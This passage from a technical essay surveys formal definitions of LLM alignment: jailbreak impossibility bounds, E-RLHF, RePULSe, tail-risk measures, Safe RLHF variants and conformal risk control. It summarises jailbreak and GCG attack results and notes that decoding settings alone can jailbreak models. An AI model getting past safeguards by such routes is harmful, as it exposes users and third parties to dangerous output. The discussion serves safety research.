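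where h is the number of harmful responses. If someone chose a point in the simplex uniformly at random, Φ(a_ε) would estimate the chance that it was in the harmful zone or within the attacker's reach of it. The factor γ_s corrects for the fact that real models are not uniformly distributed. It is the highest ratio between the density of the cloud and the uniform density, over the part of the safe zone that is out of the attacker's reach.

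The formula for a comes from a calculation with coin flips. For a uniformly random point, the chance that the harmful responses have a total probability of at least p equals the chance of getting at most h − 1 heads in n − 1 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The number of heads has mean (n − 1)p and standard deviation √((n − 1)p(1 − p)), so a is the number of standard deviations by which h − 1 exceeds the mean.

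### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,001 responses are harmful, p is 0.05 and the attacker can't change the output, so ε is 0. Then a is (99 − 50)/√47.5, or 7.11, and by the formula the safe zone is about 6 × 10^−13 of the simplex. The normal approximation is poor this far into the tail, and the exact binomial calculation gives 8 × 10^−11, which is over a hundred times more but still tiny.

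The safe zone is so small because a random point gives each response about a thousandth of the probability, with variations that mostly cancel out across the 100 harmful responses. Together these get about 10%, give or take one percentage point, so almost every point is far above the 5% threshold. If γ_s were 1, an attacker would almost certainly succeed by asking directly.

The result is sensitive to the number of harmful responses.

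| Harmful responses out of 1,001 | a | Safe share of the simplex, 1 − Φ(a) | γ_s at which the bound falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.11 | 6 × 10^−13 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| 75 | 3.48 | 0.00025 | 4,000 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | −5.95 | almost 1 | 1 |

This is awkward, because the number of responses depends on how finely we divide them. If each of the 901 safe responses were split into ten paraphrases, there would be 100 harmful responses out of 9,110 and a would be −17. The safe zone would then fill nearly the whole simplex, even though no model had changed its behaviour.

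### Why the bound can be empty

The larger problem is γ_s, because even slight concentration produces enormous densities in a space with a thousand dimensions. Suppose the cloud starts uniform, and training then mixes 3% of one fixed refusal into every model's response distribution. This shrinks the cloud by a factor of 0.97 in each of 1,000 dimensions, so its density rises by a factor of 0.97^−1000, or about 1.7 × 10^13. The bound in the example falls to about −9, or to about −1,400 with the exact volume. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even though nearly all the models still give harmful responses almost 10% of the time and a direct request would put nearly every model in the harmful zone.

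The bound is also uninformative when alignment works. Let V be the safe zone's share of the simplex and s the share of models in the safe zone. The highest density ratio in the zone, γ_s, is at least the average ratio, s/V, so γ_sV is at least s and the bound is at most 1 − s. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a failure rate higher than the share of models already outside the safe zone. If training put every model in the safe zone, the bound would be zero or negative. The same argument holds for a positive ε, with s as the share of models out of the attacker's reach.

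An impossibility result would therefore need a separate reason to think that γ_s stays small. Pretraining routinely confines models to a minute part of the simplex of possible distributions when it teaches them to write grammatical English. Needing to do the same for alignment does not show that alignment is difficult.

### Support and the attacker's reach

The theorem assumes that harmful responses stay in the support after alignment. This is true for a model with a softmax output, and for the exact optimum of the RLHF objective if the reference model supports those responses. However, the KL penalty in that objective penalises their removal fairly lightly. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) contrasts the two directions of KL divergence. The direction used in RLHF, from the trained model to the reference, favours responses that already have high probability under the reference.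 The opposite direction makes the trained model cover every response the reference supports. If the reference complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and the trained model never does, the divergence is 0.105 in the RLHF direction and infinite in the other.

Being in the support is also a very weak property. A harmful response with probability 10^−30 is in the support, but no realistic number of calls to the model would produce it. The definition depends on the total probability of harmful responses, and the support assumption implies only that this total is above zero.

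The result depends much more on the assumption about ε. If distance means total variation, moving the output by ε can raise the harm probability by at most ε. A model with a harm probability of 0.001 would have to move by at least 0.049 to reach a threshold of 0.05. Assuming that an attacker can always move the output by 0.05 towards harmful responses therefore amounts to assuming that every model can be jailbroken. Su and colleagues take their attacker's power as given, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive it from a model of how prompts shift the output. Real jailbreaks are good evidence that such shifts occur, but only for particular models and attacks.

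### Changing the reference prompt

Su and colleagues also propose a change to training, E-RLHF, which does not depend on the theorem. The usual penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If the reference would comply with a harmful request, the penalty therefore protects some of the compliance that training is supposed to remove. E-RLHF compares the trained model with the reference model's responses to a safe version of the request:

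E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_safe)).

Here x is the harmful prompt, x_safe is its safe version, and the other terms are the same as in the ordinary RLHF objective. The optimum is now the reference model's distribution given the safe prompt, reweighted by reward. Suppose the earlier reference model, which complies 10% of the time when given the harmful prompt, complies only 0.1% of the time when given the safe version. With the same rewards as before and β = 0.5, the optimal model complies 0.014% of the time under E-RLHF, compared with 1.5% under ordinary RLHF.

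If the safe prompt gave a harmful response zero probability, the new optimum would too. But a softmax model gives every response some probability, so the harmful response only becomes rarer. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) finds a similar problem with the standard penalty, which restricts training most when good behaviour is far from the reference model's. It proposes regularising towards the current model as well as the original one.

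Su and colleagues tested E-RLHF on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, using a range of jailbreak methods.

| Average attack success rate | Standard training | E-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 42.00% | 36.95% |
| AdvBench | 28.40% | 20.89% |

Safety improved against every attack the researchers tried, but the gains were modest (12% and 26% in relative terms), and more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still succeeded. The two models scored 6.8 and 6.6 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, and the researchers consider helpfulness unharmed. The change adds no training overhead and works alongside other defences.

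### Greedy tests of a distributional definition

The definition concerns the whole response distribution, but the experiments used greedy decoding. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one response, so the harm probability is either 0 or 1 and the choice of p makes no difference. The attack success rates measure how often the greedy response was harmful, and a model whose greedy response is a refusal may still have a harm probability of 0.4 under ordinary sampling. In their slides, Su and colleagues cite earlier work that jailbroke models just by adjusting temperature, top-k and top-p.

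Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 3.1 8B. The greedy response was harmful for 1.6% of them, but at least one of 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74.0%. These figures don't show how many requests would put the model in the harmful zone at p = 0.05, because a request counts towards the 74.0% even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, which suggests a probability far below 0.05. The threshold can also affect which model looks better. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

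### Requiring zero probability

A stricter definition would call a model aligned only if every harmful response had probability zero. In the triangle with one harmful response, the safe zone would shrink from a strip to an edge. A softmax model sampled in the ordinary way can get arbitrarily close to that edge but never reach it. Every such model would fail, so the definition could not distinguish a model that produced a harmful response once in the lifetime of the universe from one that did so every day.

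Truncated sampling assigns a probability of exactly zero to any response with a token in what *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the excluded region. But which responses get zero probability depends on the prompt. Suppose a harmful answer starts with "Sure", a refusal starts with "Sorry", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes "Sure", so the harmful answer can't be sampled. If a jailbreak raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.10, top-p sampling keeps the token and the harmful answer becomes possible. The model might also start with "Sorry" and comply later.

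Truncation also has a different purpose: it is meant to remove words that don't belong in the context. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as a blurred version of a true distribution of text, with some probability spread over such words. Well-written instructions for making a poison contain none of these words, so a perfect truncation rule would still allow the instructions.

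Requiring zero probability of harmful responses makes sense mainly for a system with a filter. For the model itself, a small positive threshold is more useful because a developer can set it based on the expected number of calls.

### Training against rare outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning is inefficient at reducing an already small probability of harm. The algorithm samples responses and lowers the probability of those with poor rewards, so it directly affects only the bad responses it samples. With 250 responses per training step, a type of output with a total probability of one in 100,000 appears about once every 400 steps. Training can still make such outputs less likely indirectly, by generalising from similar ones or by moving probability to good responses.

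Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. They train a second model to produce the outputs that the main model should avoid. Its target distribution is proportional to

π(y) exp(−βr(y)),

where π is the main model, r is the reward and β is a positive constant. This favours responses that have low rewards but that the main model is still relatively likely to give. Training then combines the usual reinforcement learning with a second term that lowers the probability of these responses. The target changes as the main model improves, so the second model keeps looking for the failures that remain.

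The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and responses of at most two tokens. A response counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the responses were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of a bad one exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level. Average reward hardly reflected this difference, since it was almost the same for RePULSe as for the standard methods.

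The researchers then used SmolLM-135M and Llama 3.2 1B, with responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold chosen to catch mostly egregious cases. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad responses, especially where that probability was low. It used half as many updates to the main model, which offset the extra computation needed to sample from the second model.

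They also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 sampled responses was bad. This criterion fits the threshold definition much better than a greedy test does, since a model with a harm probability of 0.001 would fail the 1,000-sample test 63% of the time. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts.

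The same reward model guided training and identified bad responses, so the results don't cover harms it fails to recognise. The models were small, and a larger model that rarely misbehaves may give the second model too little to learn from. When the KL penalty was weaker and training was further from convergence, standard methods with twice as many updates did better. The second model is also deliberately made harmful, so a capable version would be dangerous if someone stole it.

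A trade-off would remain even with perfect training, because the optimum under a KL penalty still gives bad outputs some probability. Zhao and colleagues point out that any model less likely to produce bad outputs than the safest optimum must score worse on the KL-penalized objective.

A later approach applies a threshold to prompts instead of responses. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider a developer who fine-tunes a safe model on new data and wants to keep it safe. They take a set of harmful prompts, each with a safe response, and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of that response. The log-probability may fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. A fall of 0.1 makes a response about 10% less likely. Limiting the average fall to 0.1 would allow large falls on more than 5% of the prompts. If the log-probability fell by 1.5 on 6%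 of the prompts and stayed the same on the rest, the average fall would be only 0.09, but each affected response would be 4.5 times less likely.

A yes-or-no count gives no gradient for training, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with an upper bound that is smooth enough to provide one. With the settings in their main experiments, this bound limits the average fall to 0.005, counting any rise as zero. The method therefore still controls an average, but a far stricter one in which improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others. They report that it consistently outperformed existing defences in tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 3.5 models, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. But the constraint covers only one safe response per prompt. That response's probability could stay at 0.001 while the total probability of harmful responses rose from 0.01 to 0.5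 and the probability of other refusals fell.

All these definitions classify each response as either harmful or safe, so a rude remark and a working nerve agent recipe count equally if the judge labels both as harmful. Some training methods make finer distinctions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) replaces a reward for correct refusals with penalties that increase with the severity of an unsafe output, while *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains on the average of the worst outcomes.

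## Alignment as a limit on the worst outcomes

If a judge gives each response a harm score instead of labelling it harmful or safe, a definition of alignment can limit how bad the worst responses are. Suppose model A scores 0.1 on every response, like an assistant that is always slightly rude, while model B scores 0 on 99% of responses and 10 on the other 1%. Both have a mean score of 0.1, so both meet or fail any limit on the mean, although most people would rather deploy A.

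### Measures of the tail

Value at risk (VaR) at level q is the smallest cost that at least a share q of responses do not exceed:

VaR_q = inf{v : P(C ≤ v) ≥ q}.

Value at risk for model A is 0.1 at every level. For model B it is 0 at levels up to 99% and 10 above that. B therefore looks safer than A at the 95% level, because value at risk doesn't measure how bad outcomes are beyond the chosen level.

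Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of responses:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

The worst 5% of B's responses consist of 1% that cost 10 and 4% that cost 0, so their average is 2. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that this form handles ties correctly. A common shortcut averages all costs at or above the value at risk. For B that gives only 0.1, since the 95% value at risk is 0 and every response costs at least 0. An equivalent formula, which *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses for image-generating models, is easier to optimise:

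CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / α },

where (·)⁺ replaces negative values with zero. For B with α = 0.05, the minimum is at η = 0 and again equals 2.

Under first-order stochastic dominance, one cost distribution dominates another if its value at risk is at least as high at every level, so the safer model is the dominated one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A's cost is more likely to exceed 0 and B's is more likely to exceed 1. Dominance can never rank two different distributions with the same mean, because a distribution whose value at risk is at least as high at every level and higher at some also has a higher mean.

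| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VaR, 95% level | 0.1 | 0 |
| VaR, 99.5% level | 0.1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.1 | 10 |

The tail also depends on whether a definition pools responses across prompts or treats each prompt separately. Suppose that in the invented three-prompt model, harmful responses have a cost of 1 and all others 0. If we pool all responses, 0.38% are harmful, so the CVaR of the worst 1% is 0.38. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates CVaR for each prompt and averages the results over prompts. The CVaR is 1 for the cleaning question and the email request, which together make up 10% of the traffic, and 0 for the router question, so the average is 0.10. The per-prompt figure is lower than the pooled one because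 the router question makes up the other 90% of the traffic.

### Safe RLHF's limit on average cost

Most work on costs in language models starts from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which separates helpfulness from harm. Developers train a reward model r on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model c on comparisons of harm. The language model then has to solve

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

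In practice, the training algorithm subtracts λ(c − τ) from the reward. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above τ and falls while the average cost is below τ.

These costs can be negative. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if its cost is at most 0. With τ = 0, nine responses that cost −2 each would therefore offset one that costs 18. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection.

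### Comparing the whole cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want the reference model's costs to dominate the trained model's. Their method, RAD, keeps the objective of Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on average cost with

∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q))⁺ dq ≥ κ,

where q runs from 0 to 1 and Q(q) is the value at risk at level q. The integral adds up the improvement at every level where the trained model costs less than the reference. Levels where it costs more count as zero.

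The constraint therefore encourages dominance without enforcing it. If A were the reference and B the trained model, the integral would be 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. B would then satisfy the constraint for any κ up to 0.099, even if its worst 1% of responses each had a cost of 1,000. The researchers guarantee the full improvement of κ only if the trained model is at least as good as the reference at every level. They report that in practice the reversals typically approach zero as training converges.

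RAD can also give some levels more weight than others. Equal weights correspond to average cost, while putting all the weight on the top tenth corresponds to CVaR. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings, using κ = 10 for RAD and τ = −10 for Safe RLHF to make the comparison fair. They used the same cost model for training and for classifying responses as safe. For HarmBench, which they did not use in training, they used GPT-4o-mini to compare each model's responses with those of Safe RLHF and pick the less harmful response in each pair.

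| Training method | Safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR at 90% | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR of worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

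The version with equal weights, which is closest to plain dominance, did no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version, which emphasises the tail, had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of responses, but it had a higher average cost and a lower win rate under the reward model. Its lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between its three training runs. The evidence therefore favours training on the tail, but the gains over limiting average cost are modest.

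### Confidence in an average

"95% of responses are harmless" describes the model's responses, while "we are 95% confident that the average cost is low" describes how likely a test is to give a misleading result. The second 95% would refer to sampling error even if every response had nearly the same cost.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) makes the second kind of claim. Its method, high-confidence RLHF, adds a safety test to Safe RLHF.

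1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. Training maximises reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of cost below τ. The estimate is the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which makes the resulting model more likely to pass the test.
3. The trained model answers each of the m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
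4. The developer calculates an upper bound on the true mean cost, U = c̄ + t·s/√m. Here c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.
5. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Under the method's assumptions, the probability of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds τ is at most δ. With τ = 0.15, δ = 0.1 and 4,000 held-out prompts, the upper bound on mean cost is exactly 0.1 for A and typically about 0.12 for B, so both models could pass. A larger test would make the developer more certain of B's mean cost, but 1% of B's responses would still have a cost of 10.

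The t-test also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when large costs are rare. With only 100 held-out prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of B's responses is costly. The mean, standard deviation and upper bound are then all 0, and B passes even with τ = 0.05, half its true mean cost. The test is meant to make this mistake at most 10% of the time. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't need the normal assumption, but it requires a known range of costs and many more prompts. If costs run from 0 to 10, even a model with no costly responses in the test would need about 46,000 prompts to pass at τ = 0.05.

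The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, using samples of 1,000 prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every model passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be about 4%, so the result is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But the test never rejected a model, so the runs don't show how well it detects unsafe ones.

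In a second experiment, with Llama 3.2 3B, high-confidence RLHF and Safe RLHF both met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only high-confidence RLHF met −9 and −12. The pessimistic training in step 2 may explain the difference, though there was only one run for each threshold. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts and judged the high-confidence model's less harmful on 46% of them and the Safe RLHF model's on 29%.

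### Bounding a tail from a sample

A developer can also bound a tail measure at a chosen confidence level, as an ordinary confidence interval does for a single harm probability. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The method tests candidate prompts and returns those judged to have risk below a limit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test data, every returned prompt's true risk meets the limit. The risk can be the mean, value at risk, CVaR or a measure of how unequally the harm falls on different users.

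To bound a tail measure, the method sorts the test scores and plots them against quantile level. It then raises this curve enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true curve lies below it everywhere. Any tail measure of the raised curve is then an upper bound on the true one. The simplest version raises the curve by replacing each quantile with a score further up the sorted list, moving up by a fraction √(log(2/δ)/2n) of the n scores. With 3,500 scores and δ = 0.05, this fraction is 2.3%, so the bound on the 92.5% quantile is the sample's 94.8% quantile.

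The bound has to assign the maximum possible score to the highest-scoring 2.3% of responses, because no tested scores are left to limit them. The bound on the CVaR of the worst 7.5% could therefore never be below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if every tested response scored 0. Other versions, including the Berk-Jones bound that Zollo and colleagues used for their chatbot, are tighter at the extremes.

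That chatbot experiment tested 20 system prompts on Flan-T5-XXL with 3,500 user queries. The developer's hypothetical requirement was 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness did not meet the requirement. Its response at the 92.5% quantile of toxicity suggested a bomb as a way to sabotage a roller coaster. With the most helpful prompt that met the requirement, the model refused the same request. The requirement does not limit the toxicity of the remaining 7.5% of responses, which would be 75,000 a day for a service that gives a million.

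In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) control tail risk with a filter. They sample several responses to each of a set of prompts, then collect human ratings of harm and scores from an automatic judge. For each possible cutoff on the automatic score, they find each prompt's worst human rating among the responses that score below it. They then estimate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error. They choose the highest cutoff that meets the limit, provided all lower cutoffs meet it too. In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the chosen cutoff.

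The guarantee holds even if the automatic judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge leads to a stricter cutoff and therefore to more sampling. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with LLaMA 2 7B on 10,000 prompts, where their method kept the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% within the target. But they used a toxicity classifier in place of human ratings, and a deliberately biased copy of it as the automatic judge. The main guarantee is also asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows.

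### When past and future differ

Conformal methods like this one rely on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the test cases and future cases doesn't depend on their order. Zollo et al. and Chen et al. both assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, which satisfy this condition.

The assumption fails if users start sending different prompts. Zollo and colleagues used ordinary queries to calculate an upper bound of 0.00078 on a chatbot's median toxicity. The observed median exceeded that bound, at 0.00083, on queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They then corrected the bound by giving more weight to ordinary queries that resembled the hostile ones. The new bound of 0.015 held, but it was about 19 times the observed value. The correction also needs examples of the hostile queries, which a developer won't have for attacks that don't exist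 yet.

Choosing a model by its test results also breaks exchangeability. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that picking the most aggressively optimised model that still looks safe favours models whose risk the test has underestimated. For example, if 20 unsafe models each have a 5% chance of passing independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. High-confidence RLHF avoids this problem by testing a single model on fresh prompts. A developer who kept retraining and testing on the same safety set until a model passed would lose the guarantee.

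Prinster and colleagues start instead from a model already known to be safe. They limit how much more probable any response can be under the new model than under the safe one, and gradually relax this limit while the estimated risk stays acceptable. Their guarantee accounts for choosing the limit this way, but it covers the expected loss and not the tail of the loss distribution.

### Probably approximately aligned

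*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses "probably" in yet another sense. The paper considers an agent that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. A policy's value is the expected social welfare it produces over time, with future welfare discounted by a factor γ per step. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any given state, its value is within ε of the best possible policy's with probability at least 1 − δ.

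The agent plans by simulating possible futures with a model of the world and asking a random sample of citizens to rate them. The δ accounts for the chance that either sample, of futures or of citizens, is unrepresentative. It does not measure the risk of rare disasters under a well-chosen policy, because a policy's value is an average over futures.

| Claim | Where the chance comes from |
|---|---|
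| The worst 1% of responses cost 10 on average | The prompts users send and the responses the model gives |
| The mean cost is below 0.15 with 90% confidence | The prompts and responses that happen to be in the test |
| The policy is probably approximately aligned | The citizens and simulated futures that the planner samples |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists if, for every state and action, the KL divergence from the true dynamics to the world model is below

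ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²),

where ΔW is the range of possible values. If individual welfare runs over a range of 1 and γ is 0.9, then ΔW is 10. Getting within a tenth of that range would require a divergence below about one in eight million. The researchers doubt that anyone could build so accurate a model of society, and suggest a weaker requirement. A "safe" policy avoids, with high probability, any action after which even the best policy could not be expected to reach a minimum level of welfare. If it can't verify that any action is safe, it stops acting.

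They also regard aligning the meaning of generated text as a separate problem. Their definition is still useful because it shows that δ is meaningless unless we specify which random draw it refers to.

### The level and the scale

All these methods leave important choices to the developer, including the tail level. Model B's CVaR is 1 for the worst tenth of responses and 10 for the worst hundredth, so it would meet a limit of 5 at the first level but not the second. Liu and colleagues doubt that any one level would suit every application, and train a single model whose users can choose the level when they run it. In their experiments, its results were close to those of models trained separately for each level. This makes the level easier to change but doesn't determine what it should be, and a user who wants fewer refusals could choose a lenient one.

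Shrinking the tail doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues note that worst-case training can be seen as the limit of CVaR as α goes to zero. Softmax models give every possible response some probability, so this limit is set by the worst possible response and is the same for all of them.

A second choice is how to turn harms into numbers. If the judge gave B's bad responses a harm score of 5 instead of 10, B's mean score would fall to 0.05 and B would look safer than A on average. Rankings by value at risk and dominance stay the same under any rescaling that keeps responses in the same order, but rankings by the mean, CVaR or the gaps that RAD adds up can change. Choosing a scale therefore involves a moral judgment about how many insults are as bad as one set of weapon instructions.

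Cost models trained on comparisons are a weak basis for judging how bad the worst outcomes are. They fit the difference between two responses' costs to the log-odds that people call one response more harmful. If 99% of people agree, the difference is 4.6, whether that response is slightly or catastrophically worse. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF rewards, which capture the order of preferences but not their size. They add that the same toxicity score may be unacceptable at work and fine in historical research.

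Scores with a maximum cause a further problem, because they can understate how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose an insult scores 0.9 and instructions for a nerve agent score 1. The worst 1% of one model's responses are insults. Another model gives nerve agent instructions in 0.9% of its responses and is harmless otherwise. The CVaR of the worst 1% is 0.9 for both.

A higher maximum would let the scores reflect catastrophes, but it would weaken the guarantees. In the earlier example with 3,500 scores, even a perfectly behaved model would have a CVaR bound above 300 if the maximum were 1,000. With no maximum, a disaster with a probability of one in a million and a score of a billion would add 1,000 to the mean, and a test of a few thousand responses would almost certainly miss it. Extreme-value methods can estimate the risk of rarer failures, but only by extrapolating from the same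 scores.

### When training can control the tail

Even with an agreed level and scale, training may not be able to reduce the tail without making the system useless. Tetteh and Fleming studied this in simulated robots. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the robot received penalty points for violations such as touching a hazard or moving too fast. The limit was 25 points per episode, and a robot was "tail-safe" if its worst 10 episodes out of 100 averaged no more than 25 points.

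They first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three navigation tasks. None was tail-safe, and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these robots also exceeded the budget on average. One algorithm had an average cost of 19 on the simplest task, but its cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 139, and it achieved little.

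Stricter constraints did not help. Tetteh and Fleming tested four kinds on navigation tasks, including two that responded directly to CVaR. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped completing their tasks, while the worst outcomes stayed far over the limit.

Results were much better on tasks that involved running under a speed limit. The researchers' main method, OQ-SAC, was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four running tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. It was tail-safe on none of the four navigation tasks. Simplified versions of the method also worked on the two running tasks where the researchers tried them, so the full method's design does not explain the success.

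The proposed explanation is that the tail can be controlled only if episodes that are both safe and successful are common. On one running task, every episode was safe and most earned a high reward. On one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe, and some of those earned a high reward. This is a correlation across eight tasks, and the tail was controlled only on running tasks, so some other difference between running and navigation could be responsible.

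Unlike these robots, a language model can always refuse. Chen and colleagues observe that declining every prompt would meet any risk limit. It is harder to find responses that are both safe and useful. Refusing a request for a phishing email is right, and it reduces the tail without making the model less useful to legitimate users. Refusing the question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix would remove the 2% of answers that are harmful, but also the 98% that might prevent an accident.

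## Alignment as closeness to a trusted distribution

The definitions so far need a judge to label or score responses. Another group replaces the judge with a reference distribution that people already trust, and limits how far the model's output distribution may differ from it. This limit covers even harms that nobody has thought of, as long as the reference rarely produces them. The amount of protection depends on the distance measure and the source of the reference.

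### Near access-freeness

The clearest example comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a way to keep models from reproducing works in their training data. In US law, infringement requires access to the original as well as similarity to it, so a poet who happens to write someone else's poem without having seen it has done nothing wrong. The researchers therefore compare the model with a safe model that never had access to the work. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every copyrighted work C,

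max over y of log₂(p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)) ≤ k,

where safe_C is a model trained without C. The left-hand side is the max-divergence, here in bits.

The inequality means that no response y is more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model. Adding up over all the responses in any set E gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E|x).

If k is 10, the factor is 1,024. If the safe model would produce a near-copy of a certain poem once in a billion responses, the model does so at most about once in a million. The inequality holds without anyone having to list the members of E, and it holds for every other set of responses at once.

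The limit is only relative to the safe model's probability of producing E. If the safe model produces E more than once in 1,024 responses, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that includes a whole text and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the definition permits this. That seems right when the user supplied the text, but it is less reassuring for safety, because the definition also permits the model to fulfil any harmful request that the safe model would fulfil.

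To build such a model, the researchers split the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. Each work is therefore missing from one model's training data. The combined model gives each response a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model recites one memorised text half the time, and the two models give every other response the same probability. Neither model produces the other's text, so the smaller probability is zero for both texts and the combined model recites neither. All other responses become twice as likely, so k is one bit. In general, k is at most −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models.

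Sampling from this minimum is difficult for long texts. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm, which draws a response from a model trained on all the data. The algorithm keeps the response only if that model assigns it at most 2^k times the probability that each safe model does, and otherwise draws again. If it keeps half of all draws, rescaling the probabilities of the kept responses to sum to one loosens the guarantee from k bits to k + 1, and each answer takes two draws on average.

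### Why an average distance is weaker

KL divergence averages the log-ratio instead of taking its maximum. Suppose the reference produces some event once in a billion responses, the model produces it 5% of the time, and the two otherwise agree. The divergence from the model to the reference is

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 10^−9) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / (1 − 10^−9)) ≈ 0.84 nats.

(A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) The event has become 50 million times as likely, but the natural logarithm of that ratio is only 17.7, and multiplying by the 5% weight reduces it to 0.89. The max-divergence is 25.6 bits.

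The gap is just as large if we fix the limit on divergence instead. With a limit of 10 bits, the one-in-a-billion event can happen about once in a million responses under max-divergence, but in 37% of responses under KL divergence.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a bound for KL divergence, but it requires the log-ratio to stay near its average except with some probability δ, which then appears in the bound. In the example, the log-ratio is almost 18 in 5% of draws and slightly below zero in the rest. δ is therefore at least 0.05, so the bound allows the same 5% of draws that we want it to exclude.

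### Quantilizers and best-of-n

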